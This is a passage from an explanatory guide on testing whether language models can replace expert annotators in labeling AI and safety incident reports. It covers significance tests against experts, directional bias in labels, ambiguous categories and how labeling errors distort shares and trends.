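The correction in step 6 is needed because running several tests gives the model several chances to win by luck. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which accounts for the tests sharing the same experts. With three experts, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. If any p-value is within its limit, that result and all those with smaller p-values count as wins. A p-value of 0.012 against one expert would not be enough on its own, but if the model did equally well against a second expert, both results would count as wins. Its winning rate would then be at least two thirds, and it would pass.

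### Choosing epsilon, the experts and the number of reports

The result of this test depends heavily on epsilon. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Epsilon is largest for experts because their time costs the most. In the worked case, an epsilon of 0.15 would give a p-value of about 0.06, and the model would fail. Whether the model passes on the same 60 reports can therefore depend on whether the researcher describes the annotators as experts or as skilled.

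Calderon and colleagues ran experiments on ten datasets and varied epsilon for four of their six models. Nearly every model passed when epsilon was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. They accept any value that a researcher can justify, for example by how much harm mistakes could do. For safety reports, that harm can justify a small epsilon even though expert time is expensive. With an epsilon of 0.2, a model can win against an expert whose true lead is almost 20 reports in every 100. Researchers should choose the value before they see the results, so that they can't pick one that gives the answer they want.

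The test needs at least three experts because it leaves one out and compares how well the model and that expert each match the others. With two experts, only one person is left to match. The incident-response study made essentially this two-person comparison, without the significance test. The model matched each annotator better than the annotators matched each other, but each result relied on a single person's labels, so that person's habits could have had a large influence on it.

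Each expert should label at least 30 reports for the t-test to be reliable, and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. With an epsilon of 0.1, models that passed typically needed 100 to 150. Adding annotators does not make up for having few labels from each. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) applied the test to 288 annotators who had each rated only ten pairs, and found that the individual annotators' tests had too little statistical power for the winning rate to be informative.

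That study relied instead on the average of the model's advantage probabilities, which Calderon and colleagues recommend for comparing models. Readers can easily read too much into this average because it counts every tie in the model's favor. In the worked case, the model's probability against the first expert is 0.85, which looks like a clear success but is lower than the expert's 0.90. Reporting both probabilities avoids this misreading.

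A pass also applies only to the question tested. In one of the ten datasets, annotators assessed features of skin lesions from photographs. All the models that could process images passed the test for features involving color, but they struggled with those involving shape, such as an irregular border. Anyone using a model to label an incident database should likewise test it separately on cause, risk domain and severity.

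Researchers who try many models and prompts will usually find a combination that passes. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) used the test for grading students' written answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of the 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of the evaluated combinations passed (2,423 of 5,787). The study presents its best results as an upper bound, so a combination chosen from many for its results still needs to be tested on new reports.

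### Rare categories and single experts

A model can pass the basic test even if it misses every report in a rare category. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 reports, five of which concern malicious use. A model labels the other 95 correctly but assigns none of the five to that category. Each expert scores higher than the model on those five reports and ties on the rest, so the average difference is only 0.05. With an epsilon of 0.2, t is about −6.8, and the model wins against all three experts by a wide margin.

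Something similar happened in one of Calderon and colleagues' own datasets, where experts rated summaries of news articles. The experts gave the top score for factual consistency in 89% of their ratings. Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models in the study, passed on this measure, apparently because it also gave the top score most of the time.

In an appendix, they propose giving more weight to reports in rare categories. Each report's weight is the total number of reports divided by the number in its category, where the category is the majority label of the remaining experts. In the invented example, each malicious-use report gets a weight of 20 and every other report about 1.05, so the two groups have equal total weight. The experts' average advantage then rises from 0.05 to 0.5, and the model fails the test.

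The weights also make the result less certain, because a few reports carry half the total weight. Calderon and colleagues calculate an effective sample size by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, this is 200² / 2,105, or 19 reports, which is fewer than the 30 that the t-test needs. Testing the rare category reliably would require more reports from it.

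Another adjustment applies when only one expert is available, which is common. Researchers recruit several non-experts and test whether the model matches the expert better than the non-experts do. This is useful if non-experts would otherwise do the remaining labeling. However, passing the test does not show that the model could replace the expert, and a model can pass easily if the non-experts are weak. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot fully prevent this kind of misuse, and they urge researchers to publish the human labels and describe who provided them.

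Every version that relies on a group of experts has a more basic limitation. Calderon and colleagues prove that, under their test for categories, the best possible model always gives the experts' majority label. A model that correctly identified a cause most of the experts had missed would score lower than them on that report.

### Testing for equivalence

Another approach is to check whether a group's agreement changes when the model replaces one of its members. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a human group, then recalculate it with the model replacing each person in turn. They call this a Statistical Turing Test because a model that passes is supposed to be indistinguishable from another human annotator.

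He and colleagues use an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the difference between the two alphas is larger than a chosen margin and requires evidence against that. An ordinary significance test would not work here, because it might find no difference only because the sample was small. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one for a rise in alpha and one for a fall, and the model passes only if both are significant. To base the margin on human variation, they measure how much alpha differs between two groups of people who labeled the same items and take a fraction of that difference.

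They tested GPT-4o mini on two datasets.

| | Movie ratings | Truthfulness of political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model in one place | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels in one place | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Deciding p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Result for the model | Pass | Fail |

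The model failed on political statements even though it barely changed alpha. He and colleagues attribute this to the small margin and the variability of the estimates. Random labels came closer to passing than the model did on the same dataset, with a deciding p-value of 0.092. This suggests a deeper problem, that the test could hardly distinguish useful labels from noise when people agreed so little and only one in 43 was replaced. He and colleagues show mathematically that the effect of replacing one person shrinks in proportion to the size of the group.

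Their statistical method has weaknesses too. They estimate uncertainty by drawing repeated bootstrap samples, then treat the number of those samples as the sample size in the t-tests. Drawing more bootstrap samples adds no new data, so it should not make a result more significant. On the movie ratings, however, the p-values tended to fall as the number of samples rose.

The recommended minimum of 80 items is probably too low as well. The calculation appears to use the confidence level, 0.95, instead of the corresponding value from the normal distribution. With the usual one-sided value of 1.645, the same method would require almost 240 items.

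### A test that allows different experts for each report

In many incident databases, different people label different reports, so there is no fixed panel. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for that situation. Three of the six researchers had also developed the alternative annotator test.

The new test needs at least three human labels per report, but it makes no difference who gave them. A computer draws a bootstrap sample of reports and picks three human labels for each. It calculates alpha for these labels, replaces one label per report with the model's, and calculates alpha again. After many repetitions, the model passes if the change in alpha plus an allowance is above zero in at least 95% of them. For panels of three, the allowance is

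allowance = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

If the human alpha is 0.60, the allowance is 0.04, so the model may lower alpha to about 0.56. The allowance is smaller for larger panels because replacing one label has less effect.

This is a non-inferiority test, so it checks only whether the model makes agreement worse. Omar and colleagues criticize the equivalence test because it can reject a model for raising agreement, even if the model is more reliable than a typical annotator. They compared the tests in simulations, where they knew the true labels and could make the model more or less accurate than the people. With 200 items, their test passed the more accurate models 98% of the time and the less accurate ones less than 5% of the time. With 100 items, it passed 88% of the more accurate models. For any given rate of wrongly accepted models, it accepted more good models than either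 older test.

These are the designers' own simulations, but a test on real photographs with known answers gave similar results. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Nine were at least as accurate as an average person. Eight of those nine passed, and none of the other 36 did.

| | Alternative annotator test | Equivalence test | AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model must do | Match the other experts about as well as the excluded expert does | Leave the group's alpha almost unchanged in either direction | Avoid lowering the panel's alpha by more than the allowance |
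| Experts needed | At least three who each label many reports | Two separate groups that label the same reports | At least three labels per report, from any experts |
| Suggested number of reports | 50 to 100 | At least 80 | About 100 |
| Allowance | 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the type of annotator | A fraction of the difference between two human groups | 10% of the human disagreement |

In the wider experiments, which covered 20 datasets and 18 models, models given a standard prompt passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. When Omar and colleagues counted each model's best prompt instead, the number rose to 95, another example of how picking the best result raises the pass count.

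A pass means little when human agreement is very low, because the allowance grows as people disagree more, and a model that answers at random can pass. In the simulations, random answers passed only when the human alpha was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The political statements in the equivalence study had an alpha of 0.098, well below that limit.

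A model can also pass for the whole pool but fail for part of it. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the panels included everyone, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. If a database's experts come from several professions, its maintainers could run the same check by profession.

### Why passing does not make the errors harmless

All three tests measure how often a model's labels differ from the experts', regardless of the consequences. A model that confuses two similar types of minor equipment fault could get the same score as one that labels reports of a dangerous device as user error, if both differ from the experts equally often. A smaller allowance would permit fewer errors but would not affect which reports they involve.

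The tests also count a mistake as agreement if the experts and the model both make it. Omar and colleagues state this limitation, and it applies to any test that uses human labels as its only reference.

Another problem is that the model replaces only one expert in these tests, but usually replaces all of them when it is used to label a database. In the earlier example, three experts who are each right on 80% of reports are right on 90% when they take a majority vote. A model exactly as good as one of those experts would pass a fair replacement test with enough reports, but if it labels the database alone, it will be right on only 80%, which doubles the share of errors from 10% to 20%. Taking the majority label from several models would recover only some of the loss, because models tend to make the same errors.

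The comparison is more favorable to the model if the database previously had one person label each report. Even then, a single model would replace several people who shared the work. A model that always mislabels a certain kind of near miss as a minor event would do so throughout the database, whereas a coder who makes the same mistake affects only the reports that coder reads.

An organization therefore needs a separate requirement for each category that leads to action. For example, it could require a model to find at least 95% of the reports that call for an urgent investigation, and then measure sensitivity on a sample large enough to check this. A test in which the model found all 20 such reports would not be enough, because the true sensitivity could still be as low as about 83%.

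## Where models and experts disagree systematically

A model can disagree with experts on many individual reports and still produce accurate totals if its errors cancel out. Errors that mostly go in one direction bias the totals, however many reports the model labels. Most agreement statistics don't show whether errors cancel out, so anyone who publishes counts based on a model's labels also needs to check the direction of its errors.

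### Three models with nearly the same kappa

Suppose experts rate the severity of 100 reports on a four-level scale and put 25 at each level. The table compares three hypothetical models. The first rates every report one level too high, except those already at level 4. The second is off by one level on 74 reports, half of them too high and half too low. The third never uses levels 1 or 4, so it rates every level 1 report as 2 and every level 4 report as 3.

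| | One level too high | Errors in both directions | Middle levels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 25% | 26% | 50% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Average severity (experts: 2.5) | 3.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Reports at level 4 (experts: 25) | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The model that rates too high is one level off on 75 of the 100 reports. A one-level error has a quadratic weight of 1, so the observed disagreement is 0.75. Pairing the experts' and the model's ratings at random would give an average squared difference of 2.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.75 / 2.5, or 0.70, while unweighted kappa is exactly 0.

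All three weighted kappas count as substantial on the usual verbal scale, but the models suit different purposes. The model that rates too high would double the number of level 4 incidents in a yearly chart. It would also find all 25 real ones, which an investigator might value despite the 25 false alarms. The model with errors in both directions would produce a correct chart but find only 13 of the 25, and the model with the highest exact agreement would find none.

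The early spot-checks of the MIT tracker gave the size, but not the direction, of the differences between its severity ratings and a human's. Readers therefore can't tell whether the tracker overstates harm, understates it or gets the totals about right.

### Checks that reveal direction

The most informative check is the confusion matrix, which counts the reports for each combination of expert and model label, with agreements on the diagonal. On an ordered scale, if the model leans in one direction, disagreements concentrate on one side of the diagonal. In an unordered taxonomy, the useful comparison is between the two cells where a pair of labels is swapped, such as reports that experts label misinformation and the model labels system failure, and reports with those labels reversed.

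Comparing category totals is quicker but can miss errors. The model that rates too high and the experts each put 25 reports at level 2, but no report is in both groups.

McNemar's test checks whether the lean in a single category is larger than chance would explain. It ignores the reports on which the raters agree and compares the two kinds of disagreement:

statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b is the number of reports that only the expert puts in the category, and c is the number that only the model puts there. If both kinds were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, the model missed 20 cases of malicious use and wrongly added 45, so the statistic is 25² / 65, or 9.6, which is strong evidence of a lean. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, an exact version of the test is safer. It treats each disagreement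 as a coin toss and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

The Stuart–Maxwell test takes the difference between the two raters' totals in each category and checks whether these differences, combined across all categories, are larger than expected by chance. For the model that rates too high, the statistic is 75, above the 7.8 needed for significance with four categories. For the model with errors in both directions, it is 0. Neither test measures the size of a systematic difference, and in a collection of 20,000 reports even a trivial difference can be significant, so a study should also publish the totals.

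Precision and recall for each category also show whether the model uses it more or less often than the experts do, because recall divided by precision equals the number of incidents the model assigns to the category divided by the number the experts assign to it. A ratio of 2 means that the model uses the category twice as often as the experts.

### Medication errors and workplace falls

Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify 200 incident reports from a Swedish region as medication-related or not, in *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*. Two hospital pharmacists classified the same reports independently, and their consensus was the reference. The model matched it on 192 reports (96%). Of the other eight, five were labeled medication-related only by the model and three only by the pharmacists.

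Eight disagreements are too few to show which way, if either, the model leans. The exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.73 for the 5 to 3 split. Even a 7 to 1 split would have given 0.07, so only 8 to 0 would have been significant at the usual 5% level.

Readers also can't calculate kappa, sensitivity or specificity from the raw split, because the paper doesn't give the number of reports, out of 200, that the pharmacists considered medication-related. If it were 150, the model would have missed 2% of those and wrongly included 10% of the other 50.

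The model also sorted the reports by the stage at which the error occurred, such as prescription, dispensing or administration. It matched the pharmacists on 153 reports (76.5%). The 47 mismatches would be enough to reveal a strong tendency for the model to choose one particular stage where the pharmacists chose another, but the paper doesn't break them down by stage.

*Automated Classification of Occupational Accident Texts Using Large Language Models* (2026), a Japanese study, compared four OpenAI models available in June 2025 on 2,619 workplace falls in shops and health care. The best models were right in 82% to 92% of cases on location, cause and injured body part, and kappa was generally above 0.7. Accuracy on the causal agent, the thing that made the person fall, ranged from 37.1% for GPT-4o mini to 72.8% for o4-mini.

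Even the best model disagreed with the reference on about 710 causal agents. The errors were concentrated in three categories: obstacles not listed elsewhere, "other" and "unknown". The experts had no definitions for these categories and used their own discretion. The prompt was also unclear because it asked for "the direct cause" of the fall in both the question about causal agent and the separate question about cause, so only the answer options distinguished the two.

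One physical therapist produced the reference labels, and a physician reviewed only the cases that seemed unclear or difficult. The study therefore has no baseline for agreement between experts, and some of the model's apparent errors may reflect the therapist's labeling habits. Having a second expert label a few hundred of the falls would show how many of the model's disagreements with the therapist also occur with another expert.

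### Extra causes in aviation and maritime reports

When a report can have several causes, a model can be biased towards assigning too many. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, tested models on about 100 general aviation accidents, using ten HFACS categories for unsafe acts and the conditions behind them. They also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for this task. The table shows precision and recall pooled across all the categories. Recall for GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash is calculated from the published precision and F1 score.

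| Model | Identical set of codes | Precision | Recall | Codes assigned per reference code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 7% | 0.36 | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 12% | 0.46 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 4% | 0.34 | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 18% | 0.52 | 0.69 | 1.3 |

All four models assigned more codes than the reference labels include, and GPT-5-mini assigned more than twice as many. A chart of its labels would make most accidents look more complicated than the reference labels do. The extra codes could be mistakes, or the people who labeled the dataset could have recorded only the main causes, and precision can't distinguish between these explanations.

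The specially trained model had the best pooled F1 score, 0.59 against 0.51 for GPT-5-mini. But when Ahmadi and colleagues gave every category equal weight, the trained model scored 0.30 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.37. Training had helped mainly with the common categories, so the trained model may be better for an overall chart but worse for identifying rare causes.

A lenient measure of agreement can hide the extra labels a model assigns. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Applying Large Language Models to Maritime Near-Miss Safety Data Analysis* (2025) describes a US project that extracted causal factors from 19,161 near misses and hazards at sea. Maritime experts labeled 200 randomly chosen records. The main measure was the share of records for which the model named at least one factor that the expert also chose, so a model that listed every factor for every record would score 100%.

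One test example shows how lenient this measure of agreement is. Someone moving a chair on a ship's bridge bumped an unguarded switch, which closed three watertight doors and severed two electrical cables. The model extracted five causal factors: carelessness, poor communication, bad design, poor planning and failure to follow procedure. An expert who blamed only the design would count as agreeing with the model, even though the model's list also included failings by the crew.

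On this measure, the score rose from 46–53% with a small model, Llama 3.2, to 83–94% with a much larger one, Maverick. But the project had also added examples to the prompt, given titles and short descriptions to the model, and limited the task to selected high-risk events. It had also merged 23 factors into 11, so that carelessness, complacency, distraction and fatigue became "mental lapse". Merging categories raises agreement even if the model interprets the reports no better, because confusing fatigue with carelessness no longer counts as an error. However, the merged labels can no longer show whether a shipping company needs better rest schedules or better supervision.

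The newest model named in these accident studies is GPT-5-mini, from August 2025. Models from late 2026 would probably make fewer plain mistakes, but a better model can't fix an undefined category or a wrong reference label. The ROGUE-AI study used recent models, but its only human check covered 30 incidents.

### When experts disagree with the official record

Researchers often use an existing coded field as the reference because every report has one and it costs nothing. Police officers in Iowa, for example, write a short account of each crash and separately record the type of road. For *Accuracy is Not Agreement* (Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma, 2025), four crash specialists read 50 of these accounts and decided whether each crash was related to an intersection. Their answers matched the coded field in only 49% to 67% of cases.

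*Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives* (Bhagat, Shihab and Wood, 2025) found much the same with 100 crash accounts. Four experts who couldn't see the coded field matched it 56% to 70% of the time, and kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.28 to 0.50. The researchers chose accounts on which at least one of their models disagreed with the field, so these rates don't apply to ordinary crashes.

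The officers may have been right in some of the other cases, because an officer at the scene could see the road, while the specialists had only an account that averaged 38 words. If the account is vague, the coded field is probably the better guide to where a crash happened. Expert labels based on the same text are a fairer test of how well a model reads the accounts, since no reader can recover a location that the officer left out. A model can therefore agree well with one reference and poorly with the other without either result being wrong.

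*Accuracy is Not Agreement* also tested four language models, all now more than two years old, and reports that they agreed with experts on 91% to 94% of cases. It doesn't specify which expert label it compared them with. It can't be each expert's own label, because if a model matched each of two experts on 91% of cases, the two experts would have to match each other on at least 82%, and pairs of experts matched on about 62.5% on average. The paper also gives kappa between experts as 0.25 in one place and 0.58 in another. Its figures can't serve as a human baseline, but its examples help explain why raters disagree.

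### Causes of systematic disagreement

Many disagreements start with a vague boundary between categories. The Iowa specialists classed a car struck from behind at a traffic light as an intersection crash, but not a car struck from behind while slowing to turn, because that impact came before the intersection. Both decisions are reasonable, but a model would need a rule about distance to reproduce them. Clearer definitions can remove this kind of disagreement, as clarifying the AI Act's risk levels seems to have done in the MIT pilot.

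Models also mislabel some reports because of individual words. In the case of the car that was slowing to turn, the impact pushed it into the intersection. A model based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, classed this as an intersection crash with 93% confidence. Bhagat and colleagues estimated that the word "intersection" supplied 37% of the weight behind that decision. Similarly, the reasoning model o4-mini mistook the name of a sales catalogue for a drug in one of the Swedish reports. Researchers can test for this kind of error by rewriting some reports to remove a suggestive word without changing the facts, then checking whether the label changes.

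A model that interprets a report correctly can still disagree with experts who have more information. In the Japanese study, the experts sometimes consulted fields that the models never received, such as the type of industry. The maritime experts also had extra data, although they were told to focus on the written description. Disagreement also arises over causes that a report only implies. In *LLM-Assisted Incident Coding for UAS Safety* (2026), a study of drone incidents, agreement with experts was strongest for explicit human and technical factors and weaker for organizational ones. If a model records only what a report states outright, its labels will tend to put too much blame on operators and too little on their organizations.

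A model's narrow use of the scale is easy to overlook because its average rating can still be correct, but comparing the spread of its ratings with the experts' reveals the problem. In the example of the invented model that used only levels 2 and 3, the standard deviation is 1.12 for the experts' ratings and 0.5 for the model's. Including examples of level 1 and level 4 reports in the prompt may encourage a model to use the whole scale, but researchers need to check the effect on new reports.

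Disagreements are harder to classify as model errors when the model follows the rules literally. In two of the Swedish mismatches, the model applied the prompt's rules strictly, while the pharmacists also considered wider organizational or communication problems. If the category is meant to cover those problems, the codebook should include them; otherwise, the pharmacists departed from the definition.

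### Reports with more than one defensible label

Some incident reports have no single correct label, even with a good codebook and full information. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this indeterminacy. The paper studies models that judge the output of other AI systems, but the same problem affects any taxonomy that forces raters to choose one category.

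They distinguish between a forced choice, in which a rater picks one option, and a response set, in which the rater marks every option that is reasonable. Forced choices combine three sources of variation: real differences in how people interpret an item, lapses of attention, and the way each person chooses between options they consider equally acceptable. The relationship is

O = F × E × θ

For each possible response set, θ is the share of raters whose considered view is that set. E describes how attention errors change those sets, and F describes how people pick one option from a set. O is the resulting distribution of forced choices. Ordinary validation measures only O. Different combinations of θ, E and F can produce the same O, so ordinary validation can't show whether experts who chose different labels really disagreed.

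Measuring exact agreement with experts can lead researchers to choose the wrong model when some reports have more than one defensible label. Suppose 70 of 100 reports have one defensible label, and the other 30 could be either misinformation or system failure. The experts label all 30 as misinformation. One model labels the 70 clear reports correctly but labels the other 30 as system failure, so its exact agreement is 70%. Another model mislabels 15 of the clear reports but labels the other 30 as misinformation, so its exact agreement is 85%. If any defensible label counts as correct, the first model scores 100% and the second still scores 85%.

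Guerdan and colleagues found such reversals in practice. When they tested five commercial models on rating the toxicity of online comments, the model chosen by ordinary validation performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for indeterminacy. A later version of the study covered 11 rating tasks and nine models, and the largest gap was 31%.

The maintainers of an incident database can ask experts to mark every category they could defend, and then their first choice, before seeing the model's labels, so that those labels don't anchor them. This takes little extra time once the experts have read the report. Agreement with any defensible category should be kept separate from agreement with the first choice, because a model that always chooses a defensible label can still distort the category totals. In the example, the model with the perfect score would move 30 reports from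 misinformation to system failure.

### Separating ambiguity from model error

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task itself. The method is for ordered categories. Errors of one level count as boundary errors, and errors of two or more levels count as conceptual errors. People who didn't help create the reference labels then label a small sample with the same instructions as the model. For each type of error, the method calculates

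task-driven error = m × h / (h + m)

where m is the model's error rate and h is that of the new human raters. The rest of m counts as model-specific. If the model makes boundary errors on 20% of reports and people do so on 10%, about 6.7 percentage points are task-driven and 13.3 are model-specific.

Xu and colleagues separated model-specific errors from task-driven ones on four educational tasks, such as rating the grammar of sentences by language learners. GPT-5 made fewer model-specific errors than the much older GPT-3.5, but the task-driven share of error changed by less than one percentage point on each task. They take this as evidence that better models cannot remove ambiguity.

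That conclusion is plausible, but the formula would tend to produce this result anyway. With a human error rate of 10%, cutting a model's error rate from 40% to 20% lowers the model-specific part from 32 to 13.3 points but lowers the task-driven part only from 8 to 6.7. The formula also uses overall error rates, so it doesn't show whether people and the model got the same reports wrong. If they made errors equally often but on entirely different reports, the formula would still attribute half of the model's errors to the task. Listing the reports that both the new human raters and the model got wrong would test for ambiguity more directly.

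The distinction between boundary and conceptual errors still helps in choosing a remedy. Xu and colleagues suggest adding examples near the boundary to fix one-level errors and rewriting the definitions to fix larger ones. They also consider boundary errors less harmful, but this is true only if those errors go in both directions. The invented model that rates too high makes 75 errors, all of them boundary errors, and they double the number of incidents at the top level.

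### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

Experts make mistakes and sometimes depart from their own codebook. While developing their prompt, Krifors and colleagues found several disagreements in which the model's label arguably followed the guidelines better than the human label did. A possible example in the Iowa accounts is a crash in which a driver turning out of a shopping center's parking lot hit another car about 150 feet from an intersection. The specialists labeled it an intersection crash, but the BERT-based model did not. Iowa's codes list driveway access under non-intersection, so the model's answer seems closer to the official definition.

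Showing that a model outperforms experts requires reference labels more reliable than those experts' judgments. *Accident investigation via LLMs reasoning* (2025), the study that produced the aviation dataset used by Ahmadi and colleagues, concluded that GPT-4o surpassed human experts in inferring certain human errors from witness accounts. The significance of this result depends on how the dataset was labeled. If the labels draw on evidence from the full investigation, outperforming experts who read only a witness account is a real achievement. If they are another group's reading of the same account, the model has only matched that group's judgment more closely than the experts did.

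To find out which label is right in a disputed case, an organization can ask a new expert to compare the two without knowing which came from the model. The expert should see the labels in random order, along with the incident report and the codebook, and be able to answer "both defensible" or "neither". The organization should count the results separately for each direction of disagreement, because the model may be right when it adds a category but wrong when it omits one.

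Reviewing only the disputed reports will overstate the model's accuracy, however, because any mistakes it shares with the expert count as correct. In the earlier example, two raters are each right on 80% of reports, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39. They agree on about 80% of reports, and each is right on half of the rest. If every dispute were settled correctly, the model would appear to be about 90% accurate, when its true accuracy is 80%. Blind labeling of a random sample of the undisputed reports would reveal the difference.

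Evidence from outside the report is even better, where it exists. For many of the Iowa crashes, map coordinates could settle whether they happened at an intersection. A pharmacy's records could show whether a patient received the wrong drug. No such record exists for questions like whether a bumped switch was due to carelessness or bad design, so the codebook must either define one answer as correct or allow both.

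## How labeling errors turn into false findings

People who use incident data mostly look at shares, trends and rankings rather than individual labels, and a small error rate in the labels can distort all three.

### A category that looks twice as common as it is

Suppose a database holds 5,000 reports and 5% of them, or 250, concern malicious use. A model labels the reports with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It finds 225 of the 250 cases, but it also wrongly adds 5% of the other 4,750 reports, or about 238. In total it puts about 463 reports in the category, which is 9.25% of the database. In general,

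reported share = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

where the false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity.

The resulting chart would show about one incident in eleven as malicious use, when the true figure is one in twenty. Slightly more than half of the reports labeled as malicious use belong in other categories. The usual quality figures make this problem hard to notice, because exact agreement with the correct labels is 95% and kappa is 0.61, which counts as substantial on the Landis and Koch scale.

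The false positives also distort an analyst's findings about the category. If 30% of real malicious-use cases involve cloned voices but 5% of the wrongly added reports do, the analyst will find cloned voices in about 17% of the category's reports.

Constant error rates make real changes look smaller. If malicious use doubled from 5% to 10% of reports, the share the model labels as malicious use would rise from 9.25% to 13.5%, an increase of only 46%. If malicious use stopped, the model would still give 5% of reports that label.

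### A trend with no change in the world

Error rates can change when people write reports differently. In the next year, the database receives another 5,000 reports, and again 250 concern malicious use. But journalists have started to mention fraud and hacking in articles about ordinary malfunctions, so the model's false-positive rate rises from 5% to 8%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 250 | 250 |
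| Real cases the model finds | 225 | 225 |
| Reports the model wrongly adds | 238 | 380 |
| Reported share | 9.25% | 12.1% |
| Exact agreement | 95% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The chart now shows malicious use rising by almost a third. An ordinary significance test would find this increase significant, with a p-value of about 4 in a million, because the test accounts for sampling error but not labeling error. Collecting more reports makes a false trend like this more likely to pass the test, whereas with only 500 reports a year, the same increase would not be significant.

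An agreement study from year 1 can't reveal the problem, and a small new one probably won't either. In 100 expert-labeled reports from each year, the model would make about five false positives in year 1 and eight in year 2, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change in the false-positive rate, experts would need to label about 1,100 random reports from each year.

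Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a false trend in 1.25 million comments on news articles. Human raters' labels show toxicity falling by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies in a thread, while Claude Haiku 5.5's labels show it rising by 0.93 points. Much of the difference comes from the word "you". Among comments that the human raters considered non-toxic, Haiku labeled 12% of those without "you" or a related word as toxic, and 51% of those with four or more. Deeper replies address another person more often, so false positives increase with depth. Changing "you" to "they" throughout a sample of the comments removed two thirds of the false rise.

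Higher agreement would not have guaranteed a better result. Yue and Vance prove that a model could have a kappa of 0.9 and label exactly as many comments toxic as the human raters do, yet its labels could still produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Adding eight labeled examples to Haiku's prompt raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but made the false rise steeper.

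Mistakes about what counts as one incident can also inflate a trend. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the OECD's collection for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. The search found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

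Publication dates can also mislead. *RiskNet* (2026), which describes a dataset of AI incidents from the news, points out that they can reflect follow-up coverage or later commentary. A surge of lawsuits in one year can therefore look like a rise in new incidents, even if the events happened earlier.

### Comparing companies, sectors and model versions

The same thing can happen when an analyst compares two companies in a single year. Suppose one company publishes engineers' reports that name the failed component, while most reports about the other are newspaper stories that quote angry customers and speculate about scams. If the model mistakes more of the second company's ordinary failures for malicious use, that company will seem to attract more abuse even if the true shares are equal. The gap can widen if the model also misses attacks on the first company, since an engineer may describe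 an attack without using the word. A comparison of hospitals with banks has the same weakness if the hospital reports are clinical notes and the bank reports are fraud reports.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared practitioners' ranking of security risks with a ranking based on 6,639 incidents that three language models had labeled. The incident records came in two styles, with 6,297 from software vulnerability databases and 342 news summaries from AIAAIC. The labels' precision ranged from 93% for the best categories to 13% for attacks on the stores of numerical data that AI systems use to look up text.

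Lambros and Wilson adjusted their counts for such errors, but all 323 of their direct precision checks used the vulnerability records. For the news summaries, they had to assume a precision, which they centered on 50% with a very wide margin. That assumption matters most for misinformation, which came second in the incident ranking but thirteenth in the practitioners'. Its high incident rank depends largely on the news summaries, so practitioners may underrate the risk, or the models may apply the label too often.

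*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses a simulation to show how far unequal errors can distort a comparison. The simulation had 10,000 imaginary patient records, half for people taking a new antibiotic, and three labelers that looked for a side effect. One labeler made random mistakes. The other two were more accurate overall but missed most of their cases in one group. The side-effect rates in the table are approximate and follow from the simulation's design.

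| | Correct labels | Random errors | Misses cases mainly on the new drug | Misses cases mainly on the older drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 85.0% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Side-effect rate, new drug | 50% | 50% | 38% | 49% |
| Side-effect rate, older drug | 30% | 36% | 30% | 21% |
| Estimated effect of the new drug | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 1.43 |

Random errors made the two groups look more similar than they were. The two more accurate labelers distorted the estimate more. One made the new drug look much safer than it was, and the other made it look more dangerous. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a 2026 guide, warns more generally that a model with 95% accuracy can still bias an estimate by any amount if its errors are related to what the analyst is studying.

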